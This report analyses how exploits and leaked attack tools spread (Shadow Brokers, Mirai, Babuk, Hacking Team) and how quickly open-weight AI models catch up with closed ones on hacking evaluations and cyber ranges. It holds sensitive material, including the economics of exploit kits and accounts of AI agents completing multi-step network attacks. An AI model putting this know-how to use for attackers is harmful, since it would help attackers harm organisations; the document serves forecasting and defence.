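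After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached a larger share of the firms, and the daily risk of a first attack was higher. The total number of attacks was about the same, because the attacks both started and stopped earlier. Full disclosure had a larger effect when researchers were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overloaded security staff.

The size of these effects is less clear, because Mitra and Ransbotham's article for LSE's business blog gives only their direction. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), their earlier analysis of alerts from 960 firms, found that immediate disclosure reduced the delay before attacks spread, increased their reach only "slightly", and slightly reduced their volume. Full disclosure is therefore a reason to forecast faster spread, but not much wider spread.

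The study also measured spread among targets rather than attackers. One person scanning the internet could set off alerts at all 960 firms in a day, which would look like rapid spread. Flaws were also not randomly assigned to the two kinds of disclosure. If researchers are more likely to publish immediately when attackers are already using a flaw, attacks will spread faster after full disclosure even if disclosure itself has no effect.

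The same difficulty affects a study of companies that buy flaws from researchers, tell the vendor, and protect their own customers in the meantime. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) looked at 13,249 flaws, 345 of which had come through such companies. Attackers were as likely to exploit these 345 as the others, but they started later and used them less often. The 2012 journal version also found a lower risk of exploitation.

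Limited early information may well have slowed the attackers. But security professionals discover many of the other flaws only because someone is already exploiting them, as Ransbotham and colleagues point out, so attacks on those flaws had a head start.

Ransbotham also compared open-source software, whose code anyone can read, with closed-source software. LinuxInsider reported in 2010 that attacks on open-source flaws spread sooner and reached more targets in total, with exploitation attempts coming about three days earlier. In a post to a security mailing list, dave (2010) of the company Immunity objected that one widely exploited flaw in the blogging program WordPress could skew the whole result. Any study based on alert volume could have this problem, since very few flaws may produce a huge number of alerts.

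Mitra and Ransbotham think attacks ended earlier after full disclosure because defenders also reacted faster. Cyentia Institute's later *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, which covers flaws from 2017 to 2020 at nearly 500 organisations, found slower reactions when exploit code came out first. Organisations took about 10 days longer on average to fix the flaw, and detection signatures also arrived later.

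Both findings can be right, because researchers can disclose a flaw fully without publishing a working exploit. Defenders may benefit from an early warning but gain little more from the exploit code. The flaws whose exploit code was published early may also have been harder to fix.

Cyentia Institute found that, among exploited flaws, those with public exploit code had nearly 15 times as much exploitation activity as those without. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* describes similar research and adds that attackers used the flaws with public code against six times as many companies. Together, these figures imply about 2.5 times as much activity per company, so most of the difference came from attackers reaching more companies.

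The same research found that when exploit code came out before a patch, attackers spent 98 days using the exploit against more computers than defenders could protect. Some of these differences would exist even without published code, because researchers tend to write exploits for popular software, which attackers also prefer.

### Why attackers keep old exploits

Sales records come closer than alerts to showing how an exploit passes between criminals. For *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, Allodi (2017) spent about six months building a credible identity to enter a Russian criminal forum, then studied its trade from July 2010 to April 2017. The final sample contained 89 exploits for 57 flaws in Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle software.

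Sellers offered these exploits on their own, built into malware, or in exploit kits, which are web servers that try several exploits on each visitor's computer. Standalone exploits had a median price of $3,000, and buyers had to organise the attack themselves. Criminals could rent exploit kits for a median of $400. The kits let people with little skill use exploits they could not have written.

New exploits appeared slowly. The fastest quarter appeared within 62 days of an earlier exploit for the same software, half appeared within 175 days, and the slowest quarter took more than 401 days. The 57 flaws average about eight a year across three of the world's largest software vendors, which together fixed a far larger number of serious flaws.

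Exploits first appeared on the forum a median of 93 days after the flaw was published. The median was 75 days for standalone exploits and 294 days for exploits that first appeared in a kit. These are different exploits, so the gap between the two figures does not measure how long an exploit takes to move from one form to the other. The delay shrank by about 30% a year.

Exploits could spread more quickly once they were on sale. Among those that reappeared in another package, three quarters did so within 184 days of their first appearance. This only roughly measures spread between sellers, because one seller can repackage an exploit several times. It also leaves out exploits that never reappeared, so most exploits may have spread more slowly than that or not at all.

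The slow arrival of new exploits makes economic sense. An attacker has to buy a new exploit or spend time writing it, but it brings in extra income only from computers that the old one can't infect. Suppose a criminal directs 100,000 computers a month to a malicious website and earns 10 cents for each one infected. The current exploit works on 20% of them. A new one costs $3,000 and works on 25%. That 25% includes every computer the old exploit can infect, because owners who missed the earlier patch have also missed the later one. The new exploit therefore adds 5,000 infections a month, worth $500, and takes six months to pay for itself. It will take longer if owners install the new patch in the meantime.

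A year later, owners have updated their computers and the old exploit works on only 5% of them. Another new exploit that works on 25% would now add 20,000 infections a month, worth $2,000, and pay for itself in six weeks. An attacker therefore benefits from waiting to buy a new exploit until the old one works on few computers. When victims patch slowly, attackers use old exploits for longer and adopt new ones later.

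The calculation also depends heavily on price. If the first new exploit had cost $100 instead of $3,000, it would have paid for itself in six days. Anything that makes exploits much cheaper, including AI systems that write them, would give attackers less reason to keep old ones.

Allodi's data fit this account. Of the 78 exploits that had been on sale for at least a year, Symantec had seen 66 used in large-scale attacks. At a given level of severity and forum discussion, doubling the package's price was associated with about half the odds of such attacks, while doubling the number of replies to the seller's advertisement was associated with about twice the odds. Neither result proves causation, and the estimates rely on only 12 exploits without large-scale attacks. Still, it seems a high price can limit how widely an exploit is eventually used.

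Exploits sold in criminal kits also seem to spread more widely than those that are only public. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) found that Symantec had recorded attacks on about 76% of the flaws in criminal exploit kits, compared with about 4% of flaws that had public exploit code but were not in any kit, and about 2% of flaws with neither. Kit sellers presumably choose exploits that already work well, so adding an arbitrary flaw to a kit would not give it a 76% chance of exploitation. Even so, a forecaster should raise the estimate of widespread use far more when a flaw appears in a kit than when only sample code is available.

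### How far the old numbers still apply

Most of these data are more than ten years old. The market Allodi studied sold many exploits for Flash, Java and Internet Explorer, which criminals used to infect visitors to malicious web pages. Adobe has since retired Flash, and Microsoft has replaced Internet Explorer. The delays of 62, 175 and 401 days are therefore poor base rates for attacks on today's firewalls or company servers.

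The reasons behind them are probably less outdated. Attackers can still profit from old exploits as long as victims patch slowly, and the Cyentia data from 2017 to 2020 again link shared exploit code to wider attacks. But publication alone still often doesn't lead to attacks. In Mosk's data, most of the recent flaws with public exploit code had no recorded attack.

It is harder to tell whether exploits now spread faster after the first attack, because the 2025 and 2026 series from Mandiant, Rapid7 and ZeroDayClock measure the time to a first known attack or a catalog entry and do not count the attackers who followed. If the first attack on a typical flaw now comes a month earlier, the gap between the first and tenth attackers could have grown by a month, because the tenth still arrives on the same date as before, or stayed the same, because all ten arrive a month earlier.

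Honeypots could help fill this gap because they record the internet address behind each attempt, but the number of addresses is a poor measure of the number of attackers. Suppose a network of honeypots records 3,000 addresses trying the same exploit in one week. One criminal might control 2,900 of them through hijacked home routers, and security companies looking for vulnerable machines might own another 60. The remaining 40 could belong to 40 attackers or to four. Counting addresses would then greatly overstate how widely the exploit had spread, since there might be only five attackers.

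An analyst can better estimate the number of attackers by grouping addresses that use identical code, deliver the same malware or report to the same control server. This method can still undercount attackers when unrelated criminals copy the same public exploit, and overcount them when a single group changes its tools. A forecast about "ten unrelated attackers" therefore has to specify who decides whether they are unrelated and on what evidence. Otherwise, two people with the same honeypot records could score it differently.

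## What happened when attack tools and methods were published or leaked?

An attack tool packages some of the skill that an attack requires, whereas a flaw only gives an attacker one way into one product. Anyone with a copy of the tool can alter it and use it on many targets. An open-weight AI model is similar in these respects, and neither can be taken back once released. Four tool releases between 2015 and 2021 have good enough records to show how soon other people began using the tools. The first known reuse came between one day and about seven months after release.

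### Two leaks that attackers used within days

On 5 July 2015 an intruder began publishing files from Hacking Team, an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. The files included a working exploit for an unpatched flaw in Adobe's Flash Player. *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits* (Patricia, 2015), a post for the antivirus company F-Secure, reports that Flash attacks on F-Secure's customers rose from 6 July. Adobe released a patch on 8 July, and the attacks began to decline about two days later.

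By 13 July, six criminal exploit kits included the exploit. SecurityWeek reported that at least three had it before the patch came out, and that one of them was using it to install ransomware. Exploits on the forum that Allodi studied usually took months to reach a kit, but this one already worked, and kit operators had paying customers waiting to use it.

The number of attackers using the six kits could be lower or higher than six. Two of the kits, Angler and HanJuan, used almost identical code, and some researchers already suspected a connection between their operators. But many criminals could rent the same kit.

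Spies also adopted the exploit. SecurityWeek reported that APT18, a group researchers believe is Chinese, used it in a phishing campaign just as Adobe was preparing the patch. *The Italian Connection* (Moran and Koehl, 2015) traced this exploit and a second one from the same leak to several espionage groups believed to be in China. Someone had built at least two programs for preparing the attacks and shared them among the groups. Several groups may have started quickly because one supplier did this work for all of them.

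The second leak came on 14 April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The tools included EternalBlue, an exploit for the Windows file-sharing system, and DoublePulsar, a backdoor that lets an intruder load more malware onto a computer. CyberScoop's *That was fast* reports that tutorials were circulating on underground forums the same day. On 18 April, a ten-hour scan of the internet found DoublePulsar on 35,000 computers. The security company mnemonic (2017) gives the reported number as over 200,000 by 25 April, and Check Point's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) gives more than 400,000 by 12 May.

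These counts came from different companies, and IBTimes UK's *NSA DoublePulsar malware leaked by Showdow Brokers* quotes Microsoft as doubting the early ones. The scans are good evidence that reuse began within four days, but they can't show how many people took part. Check Point says nobody knew whether one attacker or several had infected the computers.

The malware that used the leaked tools gives a better idea:

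- Proofpoint's *Adylkuzz Cryptocurrency Mining Malware Spreading for Weeks Via EternalBlue/DoublePulsar* describes a program that makes victims' computers generate cryptocurrency. It had been spreading since 2 May at the latest, and possibly since 24 April. Three of its payment addresses had received about $43,000 in total.
- WannaCry, a ransomware worm, appeared on 12 May. According to *Software is infrastructure* (2025), it infected over 300,000 computers in 150 countries within hours.
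- Cisco Talos found two more programs, Uiwix and EternalRocks, using the tools in the same month.
- NotPetya, which looked like ransomware but destroyed data permanently, followed on 27 June and caused more than $10 billion in damage.

That makes at least five malware programs in 74 days. The US and UK governments attribute WannaCry to a North Korean group and NotPetya to Russian military intelligence (*Cyber security of OT networks*, 2025), so at least two unrelated attackers were involved.

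Microsoft had patched the flaw behind EternalBlue a month before the leak. In *Zero-Day Vulnerabilities against Windows in the NSA Tools*, Schneier counts eight Windows flaws in the release, all already patched. Attackers still reused the tools within days, almost as fast as they had reused the exploit for the unpatched Flash flaw, because so many computers had not been updated.

### Mirai: more operators, fewer devices

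Mirai is malware that takes over internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers, initially by trying factory-set passwords. Its operator uses the network of hijacked devices, called a botnet, to flood websites with traffic until they fail. In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues tracked it from its first appearance on 1 August 2016 to the end of February 2017.

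Mirai's source code appeared on a hacking forum on 30 September 2016, nine days after the original botnet carried out one of the largest denial-of-service attacks on record. By mid-October, newer botnets had overtaken the original, judging by how often infected devices looked up their control servers through one large US internet provider. On 21 October, three weeks after the release, one of the new botnets attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix and Twitter.

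Antonakakis and colleagues found 33 clusters of Mirai control servers that shared no infrastructure with each other. They could not firmly link each cluster to a different operator, and some clusters attacked the same victims, which suggests that one person ran several. But Mirai botnets also attacked each other's control servers, so at least some operators must have been rivals.

The number of infected devices showed no lasting increase after Mirai's code was released. It was between 200,000 and 300,000 in September, before most of the new operators arrived, rose briefly to 600,000 in late November after someone added an exploit for a flaw in home routers, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February. One reason is that Mirai removes competing malware from each device it infects, so new operators were largely taking devices from each other. Some internet providers also seem to have cleaned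 up their networks. A forecaster counting devices might have concluded that the release made little difference, although the number of operators had probably grown severalfold.

The new operators didn't need to improve the code. The cluster that attacked Dyn had the highest lookup volume of the 33 clusters, though it showed no sign of developing its malware. Another cluster changed its malware quickly but ranked 19th.

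Infecting devices also cannot account for much of the three weeks before the Dyn attack, because the original botnet infected 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours. The new operators presumably spent most of those weeks setting up servers, competing for devices and choosing targets.

### Why Babuk's code took longer

A developer in the Babuk ransomware group leaked the group's source code in September 2021. The leak included a version of the ransomware for VMware ESXi, software that companies use to run many virtual computers on one server. An attacker who encrypts such a server can disable many of a company's systems at once.

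SentinelOne's *Hypervisor Ransomware* found few signs through early 2022 that anyone had adapted the leaked Babuk code, apart from a short-lived "Babuk 2.0" and an occasional new program for Windows. It identified ten ransomware families with ESXi versions based on the leak, which emerged from the second half of 2022 to the first half of 2023, roughly 10 to 21 months after the leak. According to Dark Reading's *Multiple Ransomware Groups Adapt Babuk Code to Target ESXi VMs*, attackers had used most of the ten against real victims.

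The earliest reuse of Babuk's leaked code with a clear date may be an ESXi program released in April 2022 by Conti, a large ransomware group. Leaked chats show that Conti had struggled to get an earlier version working, so it may have used Babuk's code to solve the problem. SentinelOne also considers it possible that Conti, Babuk and a third group, REvil, had hired the same developer. Cheerscrypt is a clearer case of copying. Trend Micro found it in several attacks in 2022 and traced it to the leaked code.

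The starting date is also debatable. The Record's *A ransomware source code leak spawned at least 10 ‘Babuk’ imitators* dates the leak of Babuk's builder, a tool for making new copies of the ransomware, to June 2021. Counting from June would add three months to every interval.

Babuk probably spread more slowly than the other tools because it handled fewer of the steps in an attack. Atlantic Council's *A Primer on the Proliferation of Offensive Cyber Capabilities* divides an offensive capability into five parts: finding flaws and writing exploits, writing malware, running the servers that control it, managing the operation, and training people. The Babuk leak provided ready-made malware, but its users still had to break into a company, reach the right server and collect a ransom. Groups that could already do these things usually had their own ransomware. Mirai's code, by contrast, could find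 devices, infect them and launch attacks.

Part of the delay may also come from slow detection. SentinelOne points out that researchers concentrate on Windows, so they can miss developments on other systems. SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware* reports that the leak, meanwhile, allowed researchers to release a free decryption tool about two months later.

### An idea that spread without the code

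At least five other ransomware groups started attacking ESXi within about two years, apparently with code they wrote or bought rather than Babuk's. REvil had an ESXi version of its ransomware by June 2021, before Babuk's source code leaked. SentinelOne took a quick look at the ESXi programs of four more groups (ALPHV, Black Basta, Hive and LockBit) and saw no obvious similarity to Babuk.

This makes the leak's effect smaller than the count of ten families suggests. If four of the ten would have been written anyway, the leak added six. Nobody knows the number, but SentinelOne thinks the code mattered most to groups that lacked the expertise to write a working program themselves. The effect of any released tool likewise depends on how many of its users would have managed without it, and how much later.

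### Buchanan's account of how techniques spread

Buchanan (2016), in *The Dangerous Diffusion of Cyber Operations*, argues that techniques tend to pass from strong states to weaker states and criminals. An exploit usually spreads after someone discovers an attack that used it. In 2013, for example, intruders whom some analysts linked to a state put a zero-day exploit for Internet Explorer on a US Department of Labor web page. Their targets were Department of Energy employees who worked on nuclear-related illnesses. After the attack became public, the exploit appeared in exploit kits, a term Buchanan also applies to packages that defenders use to test their own networks. Microsoft released a patch, but many people were slow to install it, so less skilled attackers still had many targets.

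Methods can also spread when weaker attackers watch stronger ones and adapt what they see. Buchanan's example is persistence, or keeping hidden access to a network after its owner finds and removes some of the malware. The United States probably developed powerful ways of doing this in the 2000s. Most criminals at the time lacked the skill, patience or motive, so they stole what they could and left. By early 2016 some financial criminals had learned to stay hidden for longer, though often with simpler techniques. The delay was therefore at least six years and perhaps more than 15, compared with days or months for the leaked tools.

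Buchanan also describes operations that hardly spread because they depend on something an attacker can't copy, such as a partnership with a telephone company, trained agents on the ground or a physical test site. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site, probably belongs in this group. Its developers tailored it to the equipment there, so someone with a copy would have had few other places to use the part that damaged centrifuges. A criminal would also have had no obvious way to make money from it. According to the Atlantic Council, the developers used five zero-day exploits, updated the malware regularly and probably needed close cooperation between US and Israeli intelligence.

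Attackers may also ignore an easily available technique when a simpler one works well enough. Mirai's source code can bounce traffic off other servers to make an attack larger, a technique that accounts for 74% of the attacks from attack-for-hire services. Mirai's operators used it in only 2.8% of their attacks, because their botnets could do serious damage without it.

Criminals can adopt a technique they previously ignored. In 2005, persistence would have looked like a method that only states use, but criminals had more reason to learn it once staying hidden became more profitable than leaving quickly. It is therefore safer to say that a method hasn't spread after a certain number of years than that it never will.

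### Who adopted the tools first?

The best recent match for Buchanan's account is Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones. Help Net Security's *Coruna* reports that Google's researchers first saw a surveillance company's customer using it in February 2025, then a suspected Russian espionage group in July, and found it on fake gambling and cryptocurrency websites in December. Going by when Google noticed it, the kit took about ten months to pass from a well-funded customer to financial crime. Most of the flaws it exploited were years old, and it worked only on iPhone software versions up to one from December 2023.

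The Shadow Brokers case followed nearly the opposite order. Experts told CyberScoop that amateurs were probably responsible for most of the early infections. Cryptocurrency thieves came next, then the North Korean group after 28 days and Russian military intelligence after 74. When a complete tool becomes public, a capable state has no particular head start and may take longer because it is planning a more ambitious operation.

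Symantec's *Buckeye* describes an espionage group that used variants of the NSA's Equation Group tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers leaked tools from the same family. The variants differed from the leaked versions, so the group may have obtained them in another way. The first hostile reuse came at most four days after the leak, but widespread use came more than a year after the first outsiders obtained the tools.

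Mirai and Babuk don't fit the account either, because criminals wrote both tools and other criminals copied them. DarkSword, another set of iPhone exploits, spread mostly between well-resourced users. Google has seen several surveillance vendors and suspected state groups using it since at least November 2025.

Buchanan's account is therefore more useful for judging whether a technique can spread than for predicting who will adopt it first or how soon. Across these cases, the speed of adoption seems to have depended more on how much of an attack the tool could already carry out and whether its new users could profit from it.

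### The intervals, and the leaks nobody wrote about

The table gives the intervals from each release. Coruna and persistence had no known public release, so their intervals start at the first known use.

| Tool or method | Released or first used | First known reuse | Wider use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking Team's Flash exploit | 5 July 2015 | 6 July 2015 (1 day) | 6 exploit kits by 13 July 2015 (8 days) |
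| Shadow Brokers' NSA tools | 14 April 2017 | By 18 April 2017 (4 days at most) | At least 5 malware programs by 27 June 2017 (74 days) |
| Mirai source code | 30 September 2016 | By mid-October 2016 (about 2 weeks) | Up to 33 botnet clusters by 28 February 2017 (5 months) |
| Babuk source code | September 2021 | Probably by April 2022 (7 months) | 10 ransomware families by the first half of 2023 (16–21 months) |
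| Coruna iPhone kit | February 2025 | July 2025 (5 months) | 3 known users by December 2025 (10 months) |
| Persistence | 2000s | Criminals by early 2016 (6–16 years) | Not measured |

The column for wider use counts a mix of kits, malware programs, botnet clusters and ransomware families rather than attackers, so it can't show when the tenth unrelated attacker started using any of these tools. Each entry is also a single point on what may be an S-shaped curve, so the pace could have been much faster or slower at other times. The time to first reuse in the four leaks ranged from one day to seven months, so their average would be nearly meaningless.

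Selection bias is a more serious problem. The four leaks above have detailed records largely because they led to large attacks or many imitators, so they can't show how likely a released tool is to spread. Suppose 50 attack tools leak, and attackers take up five within a month and ignore the rest. If journalists and security companies write only about those five, a researcher who searches for leaked tools will find that all of them spread within a month, when in fact only one in ten did.

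The same bias probably makes the usual interval between release and reuse look shorter than it is. Investigators study leaks that cause a crisis within weeks, but they may never look into one that a few criminals pick up three years later. SentinelOne discovered how far Babuk's code had spread only by searching ransomware samples for a distinctive piece of text.

One partial remedy is to look at everything in the same release. The Shadow Brokers published many tools, but in Xconomy's *Proofpoint Uncovers Second Cyberattack That Uses Stolen NSA Tools*, a Proofpoint executive calls the exploit and backdoor behind WannaCry and Adylkuzz "the pick of the litter". Babuk's leak included programs for Windows, ESXi and network storage devices. In 2023, SentinelOne said only that attackers might turn to the storage version next. Even these well-known leaks therefore contained parts that attackers used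 little or not at all, at least at first.

Less famous releases were probably reused less. The Atlantic Council found almost nothing both new and effective on criminal markets that anyone can join, and noted that many free hacking tools on code-sharing sites work only on older systems. In Mosk's data, most flaws with public exploit code had no recorded attack. A full hacking tool may be more likely to be reused than a single exploit because it is more useful, but these four leaks can't show how much more likely. To measure that, researchers would have to list tools as they came out, before anyone knew which would matter, and follow each for the same length of time.

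## How long does it take openly downloadable models to match the best closed ones at hacking?

An open-weight release usually comes with more warning than a leaked attack tool, because a closed model tends to show the same ability first. Forecasters can measure the lag from that date. In 2026, the best open-weight models matched closed ones on most hacking tests after about four to seven months, but the measured lag for the same models can also be three months or nearly eight, depending on the test and the dates used.

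### What closed models could do, and when

Researchers often express hacking ability as a time horizon. They estimate how long each task in a set would take a human expert, then find the task length at which a model succeeds a fixed share of the time. A model with a 50% time horizon of three hours completes about half of the tasks that would take an expert three hours. The model may take only minutes, and it may still fail at some tasks that people finish quickly.

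The research firm Lyptus ran such a study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex in early 2026. It doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period and every 5.7 months since 2024. Extending the faster trend back to the start of 2024 gives a horizon of roughly nine minutes, which is enough for a short exercise but not for a whole break-in.

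The measured time horizon depends heavily on the tasks. Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, used five other sets of hacking tasks and found a horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025, while Lyptus's trend implies about 80 minutes for the same date. The doubling times are much closer, at about five months for Peters and 5.7 for Lyptus, so a forecaster can trust the doubling time more than the horizon itself.

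The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses a stricter standard of 80% success. Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with the eight months AISI had estimated three months earlier. Leaving out any single model keeps the new estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did far better than the trend predicted. AISI's tasks can't show how much better, because only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt.

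AISI tests longer attacks on cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that no model had finished this attack before Mythos Preview, which did so in three of ten attempts. Within weeks, GPT-5.5 finished it in two of ten attempts (three of ten in AISI's later figures).

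That Mythos Preview result came from an early version of the model. A newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a range no model had completed before, in three of ten. The frontier can therefore advance even when no new model is released.

### Was the jump of April 2026 real?

Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated Mythos Preview's hacking capabilities. GPT-5.5 scored about as well on several tests, and its release did not lead to a disaster. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months). On the earlier trend, closed models would have reached Mythos Preview's level in about November 2026.

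Epoch AI says the disagreement arose because some people had compared GPT-5.5 with the early version of Mythos Preview, and because several older benchmarks had become so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

The index mostly measures exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working exploit. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Companies that used it reported many more flaws, but they were also spending far more on the search. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had already used several AI tools on their code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms.

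The startup AISLE claims that some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. If so, open-weight models may lag little or not at all in recognising certain flaws, while still trailing by months in exploiting them. But recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is probably easier than searching a whole program for it.

By the end of the year, the best closed models had improved much further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The two OpenAI models in the title compromised it without human help in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. About eight months earlier, the best published result was a model that sometimes finished an attack on a weakly defended network.

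### What agents let beginners do

Cyber ranges test the model alone, but the research organisation RAND has studied how access to a model affects people's performance. In an earlier RAND experiment, participants tried capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. They had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. Both novices and technically trained people almost always failed the harder challenges, and the chatbots made no statistically significant difference.

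In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to the agent Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process got stuck. They conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now carry out attacks that were out of reach for non-experts a year earlier.

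The 2025 participants had older models, and they had chatbots that gave advice instead of agents that carried out the work, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered more. The researchers also ran the agent themselves instead of watching beginners use it, but the prompts were so simple that a beginner could plausibly have written them.

On 16 June 2026, nine days before RAND's study came out, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rates its hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was released in February. Sperisen and colleagues did not test GLM-5.2 on the challenges in RAND's study, but anyone could probably have downloaded a model able to solve many of them about four months after Opus 4.6 appeared.

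### How evaluators measure the lag

An evaluator measures an open-weight model's lag by testing it, finding a closed model with about the same score, and calculating the time between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, does this for two kinds of test.

On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. In The Last Ones, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months. It had found a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025.

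AISI considers the simulated network result weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. The estimate also describes only the best open-weight model at the time. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in The Last Ones it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been the best closed model even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on that test, though the exact lag is unknown.

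Other evaluators got similar results with different methods. Lyptus put the average lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. CAISI combines several benchmarks into a scale on which a model 400 points weaker than another has a tenth of the odds of solving a task, so it has a 9% chance where the stronger model has 50%. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was four months behind at hacking and six months behind in overall ability.

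### Two Kimi models in five months

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, whose weights it planned to publish later that month. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model was still far behind at writing exploits. The test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and scores how far it gets towards a full exploit. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. In *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, Shen (2026) gives an average of 76% for the top US models. Those models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

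A large gap in scores does not have to mean a long lag, however. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured 41% on ExploitBench for GPT-5.5, from April. Kimi K3 scored between GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, whose hacking ability CAISI had matched to that of a closed model from February. This suggests that Kimi K3 was about three to five months behind. The estimate is rough, partly because GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one report and 24% in the other. But Kimi K3 probably looked so weak mainly because closed models had just improved so much.

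In The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, making it the first open-weight model to do so. The first closed model that could finish it was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected firms on 7 April, so the lag was a little over three months.

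That figure depends on counting a single success as enough. The most capable closed models finished in six and seven of ten attempts. No open-weight model had reached that level of reliability by July, so nobody could yet calculate the lag for it. This censoring again makes lags look short, because the abilities that take longest to reach open-weight models are missing from the data. One success in ten is also weak evidence about Kimi K3's reliability. A model with a true success rate of 2% would succeed exactly once in ten attempts about 17% of the time, and one with a rate of 30% would do so about 12% of the time.

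Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with a closed model from June on three new ranges, all with better security than The Last Ones. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

- Doing Life is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On average they reached steps 20 and 19.
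- In Doing Life Advanced, the attacker starts outside the network with no password. Kimi K3.1 Pro finished once in ten attempts. Mythos 5 never got past step 21, though the two models' average results were similar.
- Neither model got through Zero Energy in 12 attempts.

The new Kimi model was about four and a half months behind the best closed models at hacking, even though Moonshot said it had reduced the model's hacking ability (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). AISI concludes that the lag has "broadly held" since July, while open-weight models have become better at hacking.

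With ten attempts each, three successes against two does not rule out a large difference in either direction. AISI also did not test how well Kimi K3.1 Pro writes exploits, a skill at which Kimi K3 was far behind in July, so the newer model may still be far behind at that skill even if it has caught up on simulated networks.

The main estimates so far are these:

| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag in months |
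|---|---|---|---|
| Models from January to September 2025 | AISI's internal tests | not given | 6–10 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | none (worse than Sonnet 4.5) | over 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI's short tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Opus 4.5 | almost 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's combined hacking score | Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | First complete run of The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 |
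| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three newer ranges | Mythos 5 | 4.5 |

### Why the lag depends on the test, the dates and the effort

Models have different strengths, so an open-weight model can appear to have caught up with a closed one on one test while remaining far behind on another. CAISI tested OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and Anthropic's closed Opus 4 on two sets of about 40 tasks each. On Cybench, which consists of capture-the-flag challenges, gpt-oss scored 50% and Opus 4 scored 47%. On CVE-Bench, which requires exploiting flaws in web applications, gpt-oss scored 42% and Opus 4 scored 67%.

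Open models may take longer to match closed ones on long attacks, because a single weakness can keep a model from reaching any of the later steps. In The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

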